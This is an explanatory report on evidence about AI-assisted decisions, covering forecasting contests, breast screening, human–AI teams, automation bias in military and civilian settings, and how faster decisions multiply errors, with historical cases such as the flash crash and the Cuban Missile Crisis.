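Forecasts of world events avoid the missing-outcome problem, because the outcome usually becomes known whatever the forecaster decides. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, has compared people with "bots", programs that search the news and use language models to estimate probabilities. Both answer the same questions, and the bots can't see the human forecasts. Typical questions have been how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by a given date. Metaculus combines the answers of ten professional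 forecasters into one team forecast and does the same for ten leading bots. In the spring 2026 round, it chose those bots by their results on other questions, so luck on the test questions did not affect the selection.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores for every season in which the two teams met. A score of zero would mean they did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
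|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bots' probability for the actual outcome divided by the professionals' probability for it. A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 82 percent as much probability as the professionals did, compared with 99.7 percent at a score of −0.26.

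The summer gap is far too small to show that the professionals were better, but it doesn't prove a tie. In spring, with 99 questions, the plausible range ran from a human lead of almost five points to a bot lead of more than two. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in summer, down from nine in spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so an agency that bought a bot without checking its record could do much worse than the professionals.

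Results from other forecasting tests are similar. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), written by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, reports that bots held first, fourth and fifth place on 20 August in the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. On the ForecastBench test, the best models have probably caught up with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that superforecasters were still ahead there in October 2025, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for GPT-4.5 (lower is better).

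Dominus (2026) argues in *The Copier Line* that a program that copied market prices would do well on some ForecastBench questions without any judgement of its own. These questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and forecasters receive the current market price. By August 2026, none of the 527 forecasters tested had clearly beaten that price. This is a good objection to the ForecastBench result, but it applies less to the Metaculus tournaments, where many questions have no such price to copy.

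The professionals are much harder to match than ordinary officials, whose quick judgements about world affairs were badly overconfident in Friedman's surveys. A bot that matches the professionals would very probably beat most officials on questions like these, though the professionals and officials have not answered the same questions.

### Breast screening

The best evidence from a working public service is a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Researchers randomly assigned the women to standard or AI-supported breast screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each X-ray. In AI-supported screening, AI decided whether one or two radiologists should read it and marked suspicious areas for them. The researchers then counted "interval" cancers,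 which doctors diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years. This count supplies much of the missing outcome because it reveals cancers that the screening overlooked.

Screening with AI found 80.5 percent of the cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5 percent of the women who did not have cancer, so AI improved detection without raising the rate of false alarms. It also reduced the radiologists' workload.

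Interval cancers fell only from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000 women, and chance could explain the difference. Based on the percentages, screening with AI found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and standard screening about 5.0. So the AI group had 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 found at screening but only 0.2 fewer found later. Some of the extra cancers might have surfaced after the trial ended, and some might never have caused harm. Doctors worry most about the second possibility with in-situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue. It is reassuring that the AI's advantage appeared for invasive cancers and not for in-situ ones.

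This trial compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who didn't. It shows that AI improved the service, but not whether the AI would have done better or worse alone.

### Judgements that no event settles

AI has done worse where the only available answer is an expert's opinion. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Experienced researchers had already scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The team kept 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers felt confident and the scores were far apart. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts 60 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent, and the team estimates that another researcher would agree 77 percent of the time.

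Almost all the models scored so close to 50 percent that they might have been guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which Baig and colleagues count among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. With 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so the test cannot reliably rank the models.

The comparison was also uneven. Readers discussing *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong pointed out that the researchers could talk to each other while the models could not, and that neither had much time. More seriously, nobody carried out the proposed research. The test measures agreement with experts, so a model with better judgement than the experts would lose points whenever it disagreed with them.

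In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) used tasks with measurable results and got the opposite answer. Each model designed a series of experiments on one of eight AI research problems, while a separate program wrote the code. Sherburn measured how much computing each needed to reach a given score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human expert on each task (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt.

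Sherburn gave the models their problems, and choosing a problem may be harder for them than solving one. Hall and Myers's *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (2026) reports a test based on the work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than the published ones but mostly failed to pick better questions. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, asked models to invent new tests for its researchers to use. Its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

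One explanation is that developers train models heavily on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, and have no equally good way to train them on tasks without such answers. Another is that these tests use human opinion as the answer key, which makes it nearly impossible for a model to outscore people. Both are probably true. An institution that wants to use AI for such judgements currently has little evidence that it would help.

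### People and AI together

Most institutions plan to have a person use the AI's advice, hoping that each will correct the other's mistakes. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed the differences in standard deviations because the experiments used different kinds of score. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

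The result depended on which was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 worse than the AI alone. Two tasks from a single study show the difference:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds in pictures | 73% right | 81% right | 90% right |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% right | 55% right | 69% right |

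If the people and the AI made their mistakes independently, at least one of them would be right on about 95 percent of the birds and 88 percent of the reviews. People working with the AI achieved most of that possible gain on the birds, but on the reviews they did worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people can tell when to trust the AI only if they are good at the task themselves. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average.

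Combinations of people and AI did worse when people chose between fixed options, as they do in much official work, than when they created something. The person made the final decision in more than 95 percent of the combinations. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and mostly test older AI. Today's models are better than people at more tasks, which could make it more common for combining the two to hurt performance. The law requires a human decision-maker for many state decisions, and for those the improvement over people alone is the more useful figure.

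Newer work suggests a better way to combine human and AI judgment. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of some 2,100 written medical cases. Groups that mixed people and AI were more accurate than groups of either kind alone, because the two made different mistakes. The study pooled separate answers, whereas most of the older experiments showed a person the machine's answer and let that person decide. An office could also pool separate answers by recording the caseworker's view before revealing the model's. However, the study's cases had known correct diagnoses, and the participants did not have to treat anyone.

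### Rare decisions

The results for screening and forecasting apply most directly to decisions that an institution makes thousands of times and can check later, such as reviewing benefit claims. They apply much less well to decisions like invading a country or closing a nation's schools.

Decisions such as whether to start a war are too rare to test whether AI makes them better than people do. By the usual statistical standards, it takes roughly 300 decisions from each adviser to tell one who is right 80 percent of the time from one who is right 70 percent of the time. A government may decide whether to start a war once in a decade. As with bail, nobody can observe what would have happened under the other choice, such as what Iraq would be like without the invasion.

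People also disagree about what counts as a good result. Some would judge a war by the deaths it caused and others by the threat it removed, so they would rate the same adviser differently on the same evidence. Courts don't settle the matter either. Caputo (2026) observes in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that when American judges examine the substance of an agency's decision, they often ask whether it was plausible instead of whether it was correct.

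A large decision contains smaller questions whose answers can be checked later. In late 2002, for example, an official or a model could have estimated the chance that inspectors would find a working centrifuge plant in Iraq by March. A government that collected such estimates from both officials and models, and scored them afterwards, would have hundreds of results within a few years. Those results would be a reasonable basis for choosing which to trust on similar questions.

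Results from forecasting tournaments may not hold for secret intelligence. The tournament bots work largely from published news, on questions where few people have a reason to deceive them. Intelligence analysts may also have to judge whether a source is lying, as those assessing Iraq's weapons did with the informant code-named Curveball.

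## Do the people in charge catch AI's mistakes?

A human reviewer protects the public only by noticing the system's mistakes. Automation bias can prevent this in two ways. In an error of commission, the reviewer acts on wrong advice, for example by stopping a family's benefits because the system wrongly indicated that they had left the country. In an error of omission, the reviewer misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, such as a fraudulent claim that it scored as safe.

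Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, rejected a computer's false warning of a missile attack. On the night of 26 September 1983 he was on duty at a command centre that used satellites to watch for American missile launches. The computer reported one launch and then four more. Petrov could not fire anything, but his superiors relied on him to tell them whether a warning was real, and he told them it was a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles. Ground radar had found nothing, and he knew that the satellite system was new and unreliable. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket flames.

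Petrov wasn't certain the alarm was false, but attacks were so rare that a false alarm was more likely than a real one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a real attack happens on one night in 100,000 and the system raises a false alarm on one night in 1,000. About 99 in every 100 alarms will then be false, even if the system never misses an attack.

In the 2003 Iraq war, American crews operating the Patriot air-defence system trusted it when it misidentified two friendly aircraft. On 23 March the system classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming anti-radar missile, and a crew shot it down, killing both men aboard. On 2 April the system mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile, and another crew shot it down, killing the pilot. The crews were partly doing what their organisation had taught them to do. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe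 a cascade of human and machine failures, made easier by an established practice of defaulting to the automatic settings.

People also overrule machines that are right. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, overruled it.

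Errors of omission are harder to illustrate because they leave little trace. A benefits office might have 10,000 claims, of which 100 are fraudulent, and a model that flags 300 claims, including 70 of the frauds. Even if the caseworkers judge every flagged claim correctly, 30 frauds remain among the other 9,700, and someone checking those at random would have to open about 320 files on average to find one. This is one reason it matters that Britain's benefits department mixes unflagged requests into its caseworkers' queue. Experimenters have paid much more attention to errors of commission, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not detect omissions.

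### Friend or enemy aircraft?

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest of the military experiments, with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds, they judged ten more aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and part of the picture hidden. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could keep or change their first answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was a human analyst or an algorithm, whether it had finished its testing and training, and whether its advice was right.

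People changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. The adviser would have disagreed with them about half the time, so they probably gave way in nearly half of the disagreements.

People who knew least about AI changed their answers about 20 percent of the time when given advice from an algorithm. People with a moderate background in AI did so 25 percent of the time, and those with the most did so 16 percent of the time. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the overconfidence of beginners, who know enough to be impressed by a technology but not enough to see its limits.

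These differences are modest, and they measure reliance rather than error. Half the advice was correct, so people who changed fewer answers may have rejected good advice as well as bad. There is some evidence that knowledge of AI improved people's choices. Among those who had done badly during practice, the share of changes that improved their answers rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as their AI background increased.

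In 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The comparison used the easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the answer against a guide. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer 8.3 percent of the time, compared with 18.2 percent for the survey group, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

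Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the gap, though they say they cannot prove it. Skill may also explain it, since the cadets got 77 percent of their practice answers right, while the public got 52 percent, barely better than chance. Someone who can see the right answer has good reason to keep it, and a statistical adjustment may not fully remove that advantage. Timing is another possible explanation, because the cadets took the test three years after the public did, and many people first used a chatbot in those years.

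The catch rates must be lower than 100 percent minus these figures, which is 82 percent for the public and 92 percent for the cadets. Some participants had already made the same mistake as the AI before hearing its advice, so they had no reason to switch and their answers stayed wrong.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds, which would make algorithm aversion far more common than automation bias. This figure is almost certainly too high. The advice was correct in only about half the rounds, so people would have had to reject roughly nine in ten correct recommendations. The count probably includes everyone who kept an answer that was already right. The experiment is fairly good evidence that cadets accepted bad advice less often than the public did, but it shows very little about how often either group rejected good advice.

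One other result is encouraging. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser with extensive testing as for one still in testing, and hardly cared whether it was human or artificial. The young members of the public made almost no distinction between tested and untested advisers. (In this experiment the tested advisers were no more accurate, because the researchers had set the accuracy at random. Paying attention to testing helps only when the testing means something.)

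### Soldiers judging strikes

In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross tested whether soldiers will approve whatever a targeting system recommends, as many legal scholars have assumed. They asked 2,015 Israeli military personnel using a close replica of a real targeting system whether to approve strikes, telling some that the intelligence came from the system and others that it came from human officers.

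Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports no evidence of automation bias. In one experiment, participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from people rather than from a machine, especially when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. This gap disappeared in a second experiment, where participants received more detail about the intelligence behind each recommendation. Shereshevsky warns against relying too much on a single study.

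This finding seriously challenges the usual assumption, because the participants were military personnel and the task was close to one that armies perform. But the study compares trust in two sources, and a person can trust one less than the other and still trust both too much. Suppose 20 of every 100 recommendations are wrong, whether they come from officers or software, and soldiers approve 80 of every 100 strikes that officers recommend and 65 of every 100 that software recommends. The soldiers trust the software less, but if they can't tell good recommendations from bad, they will still approve about 13 of its 20 wrong ones.

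Decision-makers' attitudes may matter as well as the source of the advice. In the comments on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), a reader of the paper noted that participants who felt more vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes. Another reader wondered whether participants had behaved more carefully because they knew researchers were watching.

The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices* describes experiments in which AI input made no detectable difference to people's decisions, apparently because they trusted what they could see for themselves. The researchers caution that this may not hold on a real battlefield.

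### Cognitive surrender

Outside the armed forces, people have followed wrong answers much more readily. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10.

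Participants with access to a chatbot could choose whether and how much to consult it. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short, confident explanation. In the first experiment, with 359 people, participants opened the chat on a little over half the puzzles. When they opened it and the chatbot was wrong, they gave its answer 80 percent of the time. Across all three experiments, they did so 73 percent of the time.

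Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting the AI's answer with little scrutiny. They distinguish it from sensible delegation, such as using a calculator for one step of a problem. The experiments recorded people's answers but not their reasoning, so some who gave the wrong answer may have considered it carefully and found it convincing.

The 80 percent figure also overstates the chatbot's harm. People didn't consult it about half the time, so they consulted it and followed its wrong answer on about 42 percent of the puzzles where it was set to be wrong. Many of those people would have failed anyway, because the chatbot gave the same wrong answer that tempts people who work alone. The accuracy figures are a better measure of how much difference it made.

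| Share of puzzles solved | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, people's scores fell by about 14 percentage points when the chatbot was wrong and rose by about 25 when it was right. If people had behaved the same way however reliable the chatbot was, one that was right only 37 percent of the time would have slightly improved their scores. Surrendering to a machine can therefore help, but it is a mistake for people who are more accurate than the machine. For example, a clerk who gets 95 cases in 100 right will make twice as many errors by adopting the answers of a tool that gets 90 right.

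The confidence ratings are more worrying. People with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 percent on average, compared with 65 percent for people without it, although the chatbot was wrong about half the time. Those who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident. An official in this position would have no particular reason to ask a colleague to check the answer.

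Participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to. Shaw describes the work as a clean demonstration of the effect, not a full account of how people use AI, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*.

An experiment with nearly 300 managers and executives also found that a chatbot raised confidence. Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, showed them recent share prices for the chip-maker Nvidia and asked them to predict its price in a month's time. Half then consulted ChatGPT and half talked to their colleagues. The ChatGPT group became more optimistic and more confident, and their forecasts got worse, while those who talked to colleagues became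 more cautious and their forecasts improved.

Everyone in that experiment predicted the same price on the same date, so it tested forecasts against only one outcome. If Nvidia's shares had risen sharply that month, the optimists would have been more accurate. The optimism could have come from the chatbot, since Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) found in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* that language models overestimate how much price trends continue and make forecasts that are too optimistic and too certain. The executives apparently did not correct for this. The result is a useful warning about confidence but weak evidence that colleagues give better advice than AI.

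### Why the results differ

The experiments disagree partly because they measured different things. Horowitz and Kahn counted changed answers, Shaw and Nave counted adopted answers, and the Israeli study compared approval rates for two sources of advice. A person could distrust a targeting system in one experiment and copy a chatbot's arithmetic in another without being inconsistent.

High stakes seem to make people warier of machines, as Shereshevsky argues, but it also matters which choice puts them in danger. Survey participants could safely distrust the machine because they lost nothing by turning down a strike. A Patriot crew may die if it ignores a warning and the missile is real, so believing the machine was the safer choice for them. We shouldn't expect soldiers who are wary of a machine's advice on a planned strike to be equally wary when something appears to be flying towards them.

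Skill at the task also helps, as Vaccaro and colleagues suggested. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got every round wrong. This is a problem for institutions, because they often buy AI for work that their staff find difficult or no longer have time to learn.

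In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. These people did not follow wrong answers significantly more often than people with unlimited time, but they were worse at finding the right answer themselves. Among those who consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer, 6 percent solved the puzzle, about 12 points fewer than among people with unlimited time. Rejecting the machine's answer may be enough for a caseworker, who can leave a payment running, but a doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis still has to find the right one.

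Payment and feedback made a bigger difference. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20 percent for the other participants. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Even these participants did much worse when the chatbot was wrong than when they had no chatbot. Most officials also don't get feedback this quickly, and a caseworker may not hear about a wrongful suspension for months.

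How people receive advice also matters. Participants in the aircraft experiments had to commit to an answer before hearing from the adviser. Those doing the puzzles could ask the chatbot first and never form a view of their own, which probably explains some of the difference. In the Israeli experiments, the extra detail behind each recommendation removed the distrust of AI. That would be an improvement if the detail helped soldiers recognise bad recommendations, but dangerous if it only made every recommendation more persuasive.

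All of these experiments differ from real work in a way that probably makes people look better at catching errors than they are. The advice in the aircraft and puzzle experiments was wrong about half the time, so anyone paying attention had frequent reminders to be careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. A reviewer who has just approved 200 correct recommendations is less likely to notice that the next one is wrong. Improving a model can therefore reduce the number of mistakes but also the share of them that reviewers catch.

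In practice, reviewers also face pressure from superiors and quotas. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI, discusses press reports that staff checked AI-assisted targets for less than a minute each. It suggests the cause was a mixture of automation bias, pressure to approve many targets, and fatigue. The Israeli military says its systems only help analysts manage intelligence. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of checks lasting seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender, a system that identified suspected militants, reflected the level of confidence commanders had decided to accept.

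If commanders set the threshold and the pace, an individual soldier's natural suspicion of AI matters less. This also makes it hard to judge from experiments how much American staff relied on the Maven targeting system before the Minab school strike. Shereshevsky and his colleagues tested what soldiers chose when they were free to refuse. Their result is credible for those conditions, but it doesn't show what the same soldiers would do at the end of a long shift with a superior waiting for more targets.

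### Is distrust a safeguard?

Reviewers who distrust AI stop some of its wrong recommendations, but they also stop right ones. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 recommendations, 100 are wrong. A reviewer who is suspicious of machines in general, and cannot tell which recommendations are wrong, rejects a fifth of them. She stops about 20 wrong recommendations and 180 right ones. A colleague who looks for specific signs of error rejects 60 wrong ones and 45 right ones, catching three times as many mistakes while rejecting about half as many recommendations.

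The first reviewer's suspicion still does more good than harm if acting on a wrong recommendation is more than nine times as bad as rejecting a right one. Many people would accept that ratio for a planned strike on a house, because the military can usually find another opportunity but can't undo the death of a family. But in breast screening, distrusting a correct warning can leave a cancer untreated, and the crew of the Vincennes would have saved 290 lives by believing their equipment.

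Petrov had specific reasons to doubt this warning, so his decision does not prove that people should be suspicious of computers in general, although it is sometimes cited that way. An officer who dismissed every warning would have made the same decision that night, but would also have dismissed a real attack.

The soldiers in the Israeli experiment approved strikes more readily on a human officer's information than on the software's. This preference protects civilians only if officers are wrong less often than the software. Human analysts also make mistakes, as in Kabul in 2021, when they wrongly concluded that an aid worker was loading explosives into his car.

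## What happens to errors when decisions are made faster?

A reviewer who catches most wrong recommendations will still let many through if enough of them arrive. The number that do harm depends on three things:

wrong decisions acted on = number of decisions × error rate of recommendations × (1 − catch rate)

A hypothetical office has ten reviewers who each work eight hours a day, for a total of 80 hours. They handle 50 cases a day, so each case gets 96 minutes. The office then buys an AI system that prepares recommendations much faster and makes half as many mistakes. The same ten people now handle 1,000 cases a day.

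| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions a day | 50 | 1,000 |
| Review time for each | 96 minutes | 4.8 minutes |
| Error rate of recommendations | 4% | 2% |
| Wrong recommendations a day | 2 | 20 |
| Catch rate | 75% | 25% |
| Wrong decisions acted on a day | 0.5 | 15 |

AI has halved the error rate of the recommendations, but harmful errors have risen thirtyfold. The caseload grew twentyfold, so even with the lower error rate, reviewers received ten times as many wrong recommendations. Because they were hurried, they missed 75 percent of these errors instead of 25 percent, which tripled the increase to thirtyfold. The share of decisions that go wrong also rose, from 1 percent to 1.5 percent.

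To get back to half an error a day, the reviewers would have to catch 39 of every 40 wrong recommendations, in under five minutes each. If they still caught only a quarter, the AI could make no more than one mistake in 1,500 cases.

The fall in the catch rate is the least certain number here. Reviewers with less time will probably catch a smaller share of errors, but when Shaw and Nave gave people only 30 seconds per puzzle, participants did not follow the chatbot's wrong answers significantly more often. Even if the catch rate had stayed at 75 percent, five wrong decisions a day would have got through, ten times as many as before.

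The extra decisions may be well worth those errors. If the cases are claims from families waiting for money, the office now gets 985 right each day, up from about 49. That is roughly 65 more correct decisions for each additional wrong one, and the office can later pay a family it wrongly refused. The same ratio looks much worse for air strikes at a tempo like that of the 2026 air campaign against Iran, because nobody can undo a strike. The extra cases may also be weaker. Investigators who can look at only 50 people a day will presumably start with the most suspicious. If they can look at 1,000, they will also reach people who are much less likely to have done anything wrong.

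### Two accidents at machine speed

In automated trading, nobody reviews each order, so stopping an error means stopping the program. Two American accidents show how much damage can occur before that happens. Both involved software that followed fixed rules and was much simpler than today's AI.

On 6 May 2010 a mutual fund company set a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. According to the official report, quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, the program started at 2:32 p.m. and was set to keep its sales at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

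High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts at first, then began selling them to one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. This raised trading volume, and the program responded by selling more (CNNMoney, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, 2010). By 2:45 p.m. less than 1 percent of the morning's buy orders remained. The Dow Jones share index fell 573 points in five minutes. Schapiro (2010), the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), told Congress that at its lowest the index was 9.16 percent below the previous day's close, not enough to trigger the stock market's automatic halt.

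A different safeguard stopped the fall. At 2:45:28 the exchange that runs the E-mini market automatically paused trading for five seconds, during which traders could still place and cancel orders. When trading resumed, prices steadied, and by 3:08 they were nearly back to where they had started. The selling program, the supposed cause of the fall, was still running when the recovery began and didn't finish until 2:51. But the pause came too late for some investors. In the 20 minutes after 2:40, more than 20,000 trades in other securities went through at prices at least 60 percent away from their earlier level.

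The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), objected that the 75,000 contracts made up less than 9 percent of trading while the program ran. This is a weak defence, because the program was designed to make up 9 percent of trading and would have stayed near that share however much damage it did. The 75,000 contracts are better compared with the most that high-speed traders and similar middlemen were willing to hold between them, which was 6,000 on the days Kirilenko and colleagues studied. Kirilenko and colleagues also found that the high-speed traders behaved on the day of the crash much as they had on the previous three days. Programs working as designed were apparently enough to cause the crash.

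A trading program malfunctioned at Knight Capital, a broker involved in about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the accident to a technician who installed new software on seven of eight servers but missed the eighth. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a signal meant for the new software switched the old code on. The old code was written to send out smaller orders until a customer's whole order was filled. But in 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted the shares filled, so the code would no longer stop when the order was complete.

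In about 45 minutes after the market opened on 1 August 2012, Knight Capital made more than 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It lost over $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute.

Knight had several chances to catch the fault. Its systems sent staff 97 automated e-mails about it before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Senior staff noticed a huge position building up at the opening. The account holding it had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block an order. At the average pace, the position would have passed the limit in about a second. Technicians looked for the cause while the orders kept going out. To try to fix it, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which caused the same fault on those servers.

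Knight stopped the orders itself, but it had no procedure for when staff should disconnect a faulty system. Its staff tried to understand the problem first, although the exchange's five-second pause in 2010 had worked without anyone understanding the cause. Ten months before this failure, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks traded on test data by mistake. It repaired that system but didn't check whether its other systems needed a way to stop.

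### Six days in October 1962

American leaders had much more time in the Cuban Missile Crisis. On the morning of 16 October 1962, President John F. Kennedy learned that a spy plane had photographed Soviet nuclear-capable missiles in Cuba, and he met his advisers before noon. Near the end of that meeting he said "we're going to take out these, uh, missiles", according to the transcript published by the JFK Library. He was undecided mainly about how much else to bomb. University of Virginia Press' *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962* records that Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, outlined a naval blockade that evening as a middle course between diplomacy and attack.

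Teaching American History's *Record of Meeting During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962) shows that the advisers were split by Friday, and that the extra time had not made them all more cautious. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, now wanted an air strike after a sleepless night of thinking. General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed services), argued that a strike was "now or never" because the missiles would be ready to fire within days.

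The group divided into two teams. One wrote a full plan for a blockade and the other for a strike, and they met again to criticise each other's work. During the afternoon McNamara and others concluded that a strike would still be possible if a blockade failed, which answered Taylor's main argument. Attorney General Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, noticed the change and by evening firmly supported a blockade as the first step.

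President Kennedy announced the blockade on 22 October, and on 28 October Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. In The American Presidency Project's *Television and Radio Interview* (1962), recorded that December, Kennedy said his 15 or so advisers had often changed their views over five or six days. He doubted they would have chosen as prudently in the first 24 hours. He had an obvious reason to praise a process that had ended well, but the recording from the first morning supports his account.

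Deliberation persuaded some of Kennedy's advisers but not others. Kennedy said that most came to accept the blockade, while the historian Sherwin (2020), in *Inside JFK's Decisionmaking During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, writes that most favoured an attack. On 20 October, the Joint Chiefs still wanted a strike, according to the National Security Council's *Appendix Minutes of NSC 505th Meeting* (2026).

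The advisers also lacked important facts. Cuba held about 40,000 Soviet troops, four times the CIA's estimate, and they had short-range nuclear weapons that American intelligence had not found. Sherwin believes an invasion would have started a nuclear war, though nobody can be sure of that. Six days of discussion did not uncover the weapons, but the discussion helped because it led Kennedy to a first step that left him other choices if he had misjudged the situation.

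Having time to think does not guarantee a good decision. Kennedy pointed out that his advisers had been unanimously wrong about the failed invasion of Cuba in April 1961. Waiting also carried a risk during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962. McNamara warned on the first day that once the missiles were ready he would advise against any air strike, because the Soviets might fire them before American planes could destroy them.

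### How rivals hurry each other

Whether a government can safely wait depends partly on how fast its rival moves. Suppose two hostile countries each choose between deliberating for days in a crisis and responding within an hour. The invented numbers below show one country's expected loss from mistaken wars and surprise attacks combined, so lower is better.

| | Rival takes days | Rival takes an hour |
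|---|---|---|
| Country takes days | 2 | 8 |
| Country takes an hour | 1 | 5 |

The country loses less by responding within an hour, whatever the rival does. The same is true for the rival, so both respond within an hour and lose 5 each. If both had taken days, they would have lost only 2 each.

Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, argues that military AI is creating pressure to decide faster. Forces that process information faster push their adversaries to match them, and leaders may feel compelled to approve a response before they understand what is happening. Garcia argues from incentives and does not measure how much decision time any government has lost.

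In financial markets on the days before the flash crash, when high-speed traders bought more than they sold in one second, prices rose in the next second and stayed higher for at least 20 seconds. Kirilenko and colleagues think this fits a theory in which slightly faster traders profit from others' out-of-date prices. However fast a trader is, they can still lose to someone a little faster.

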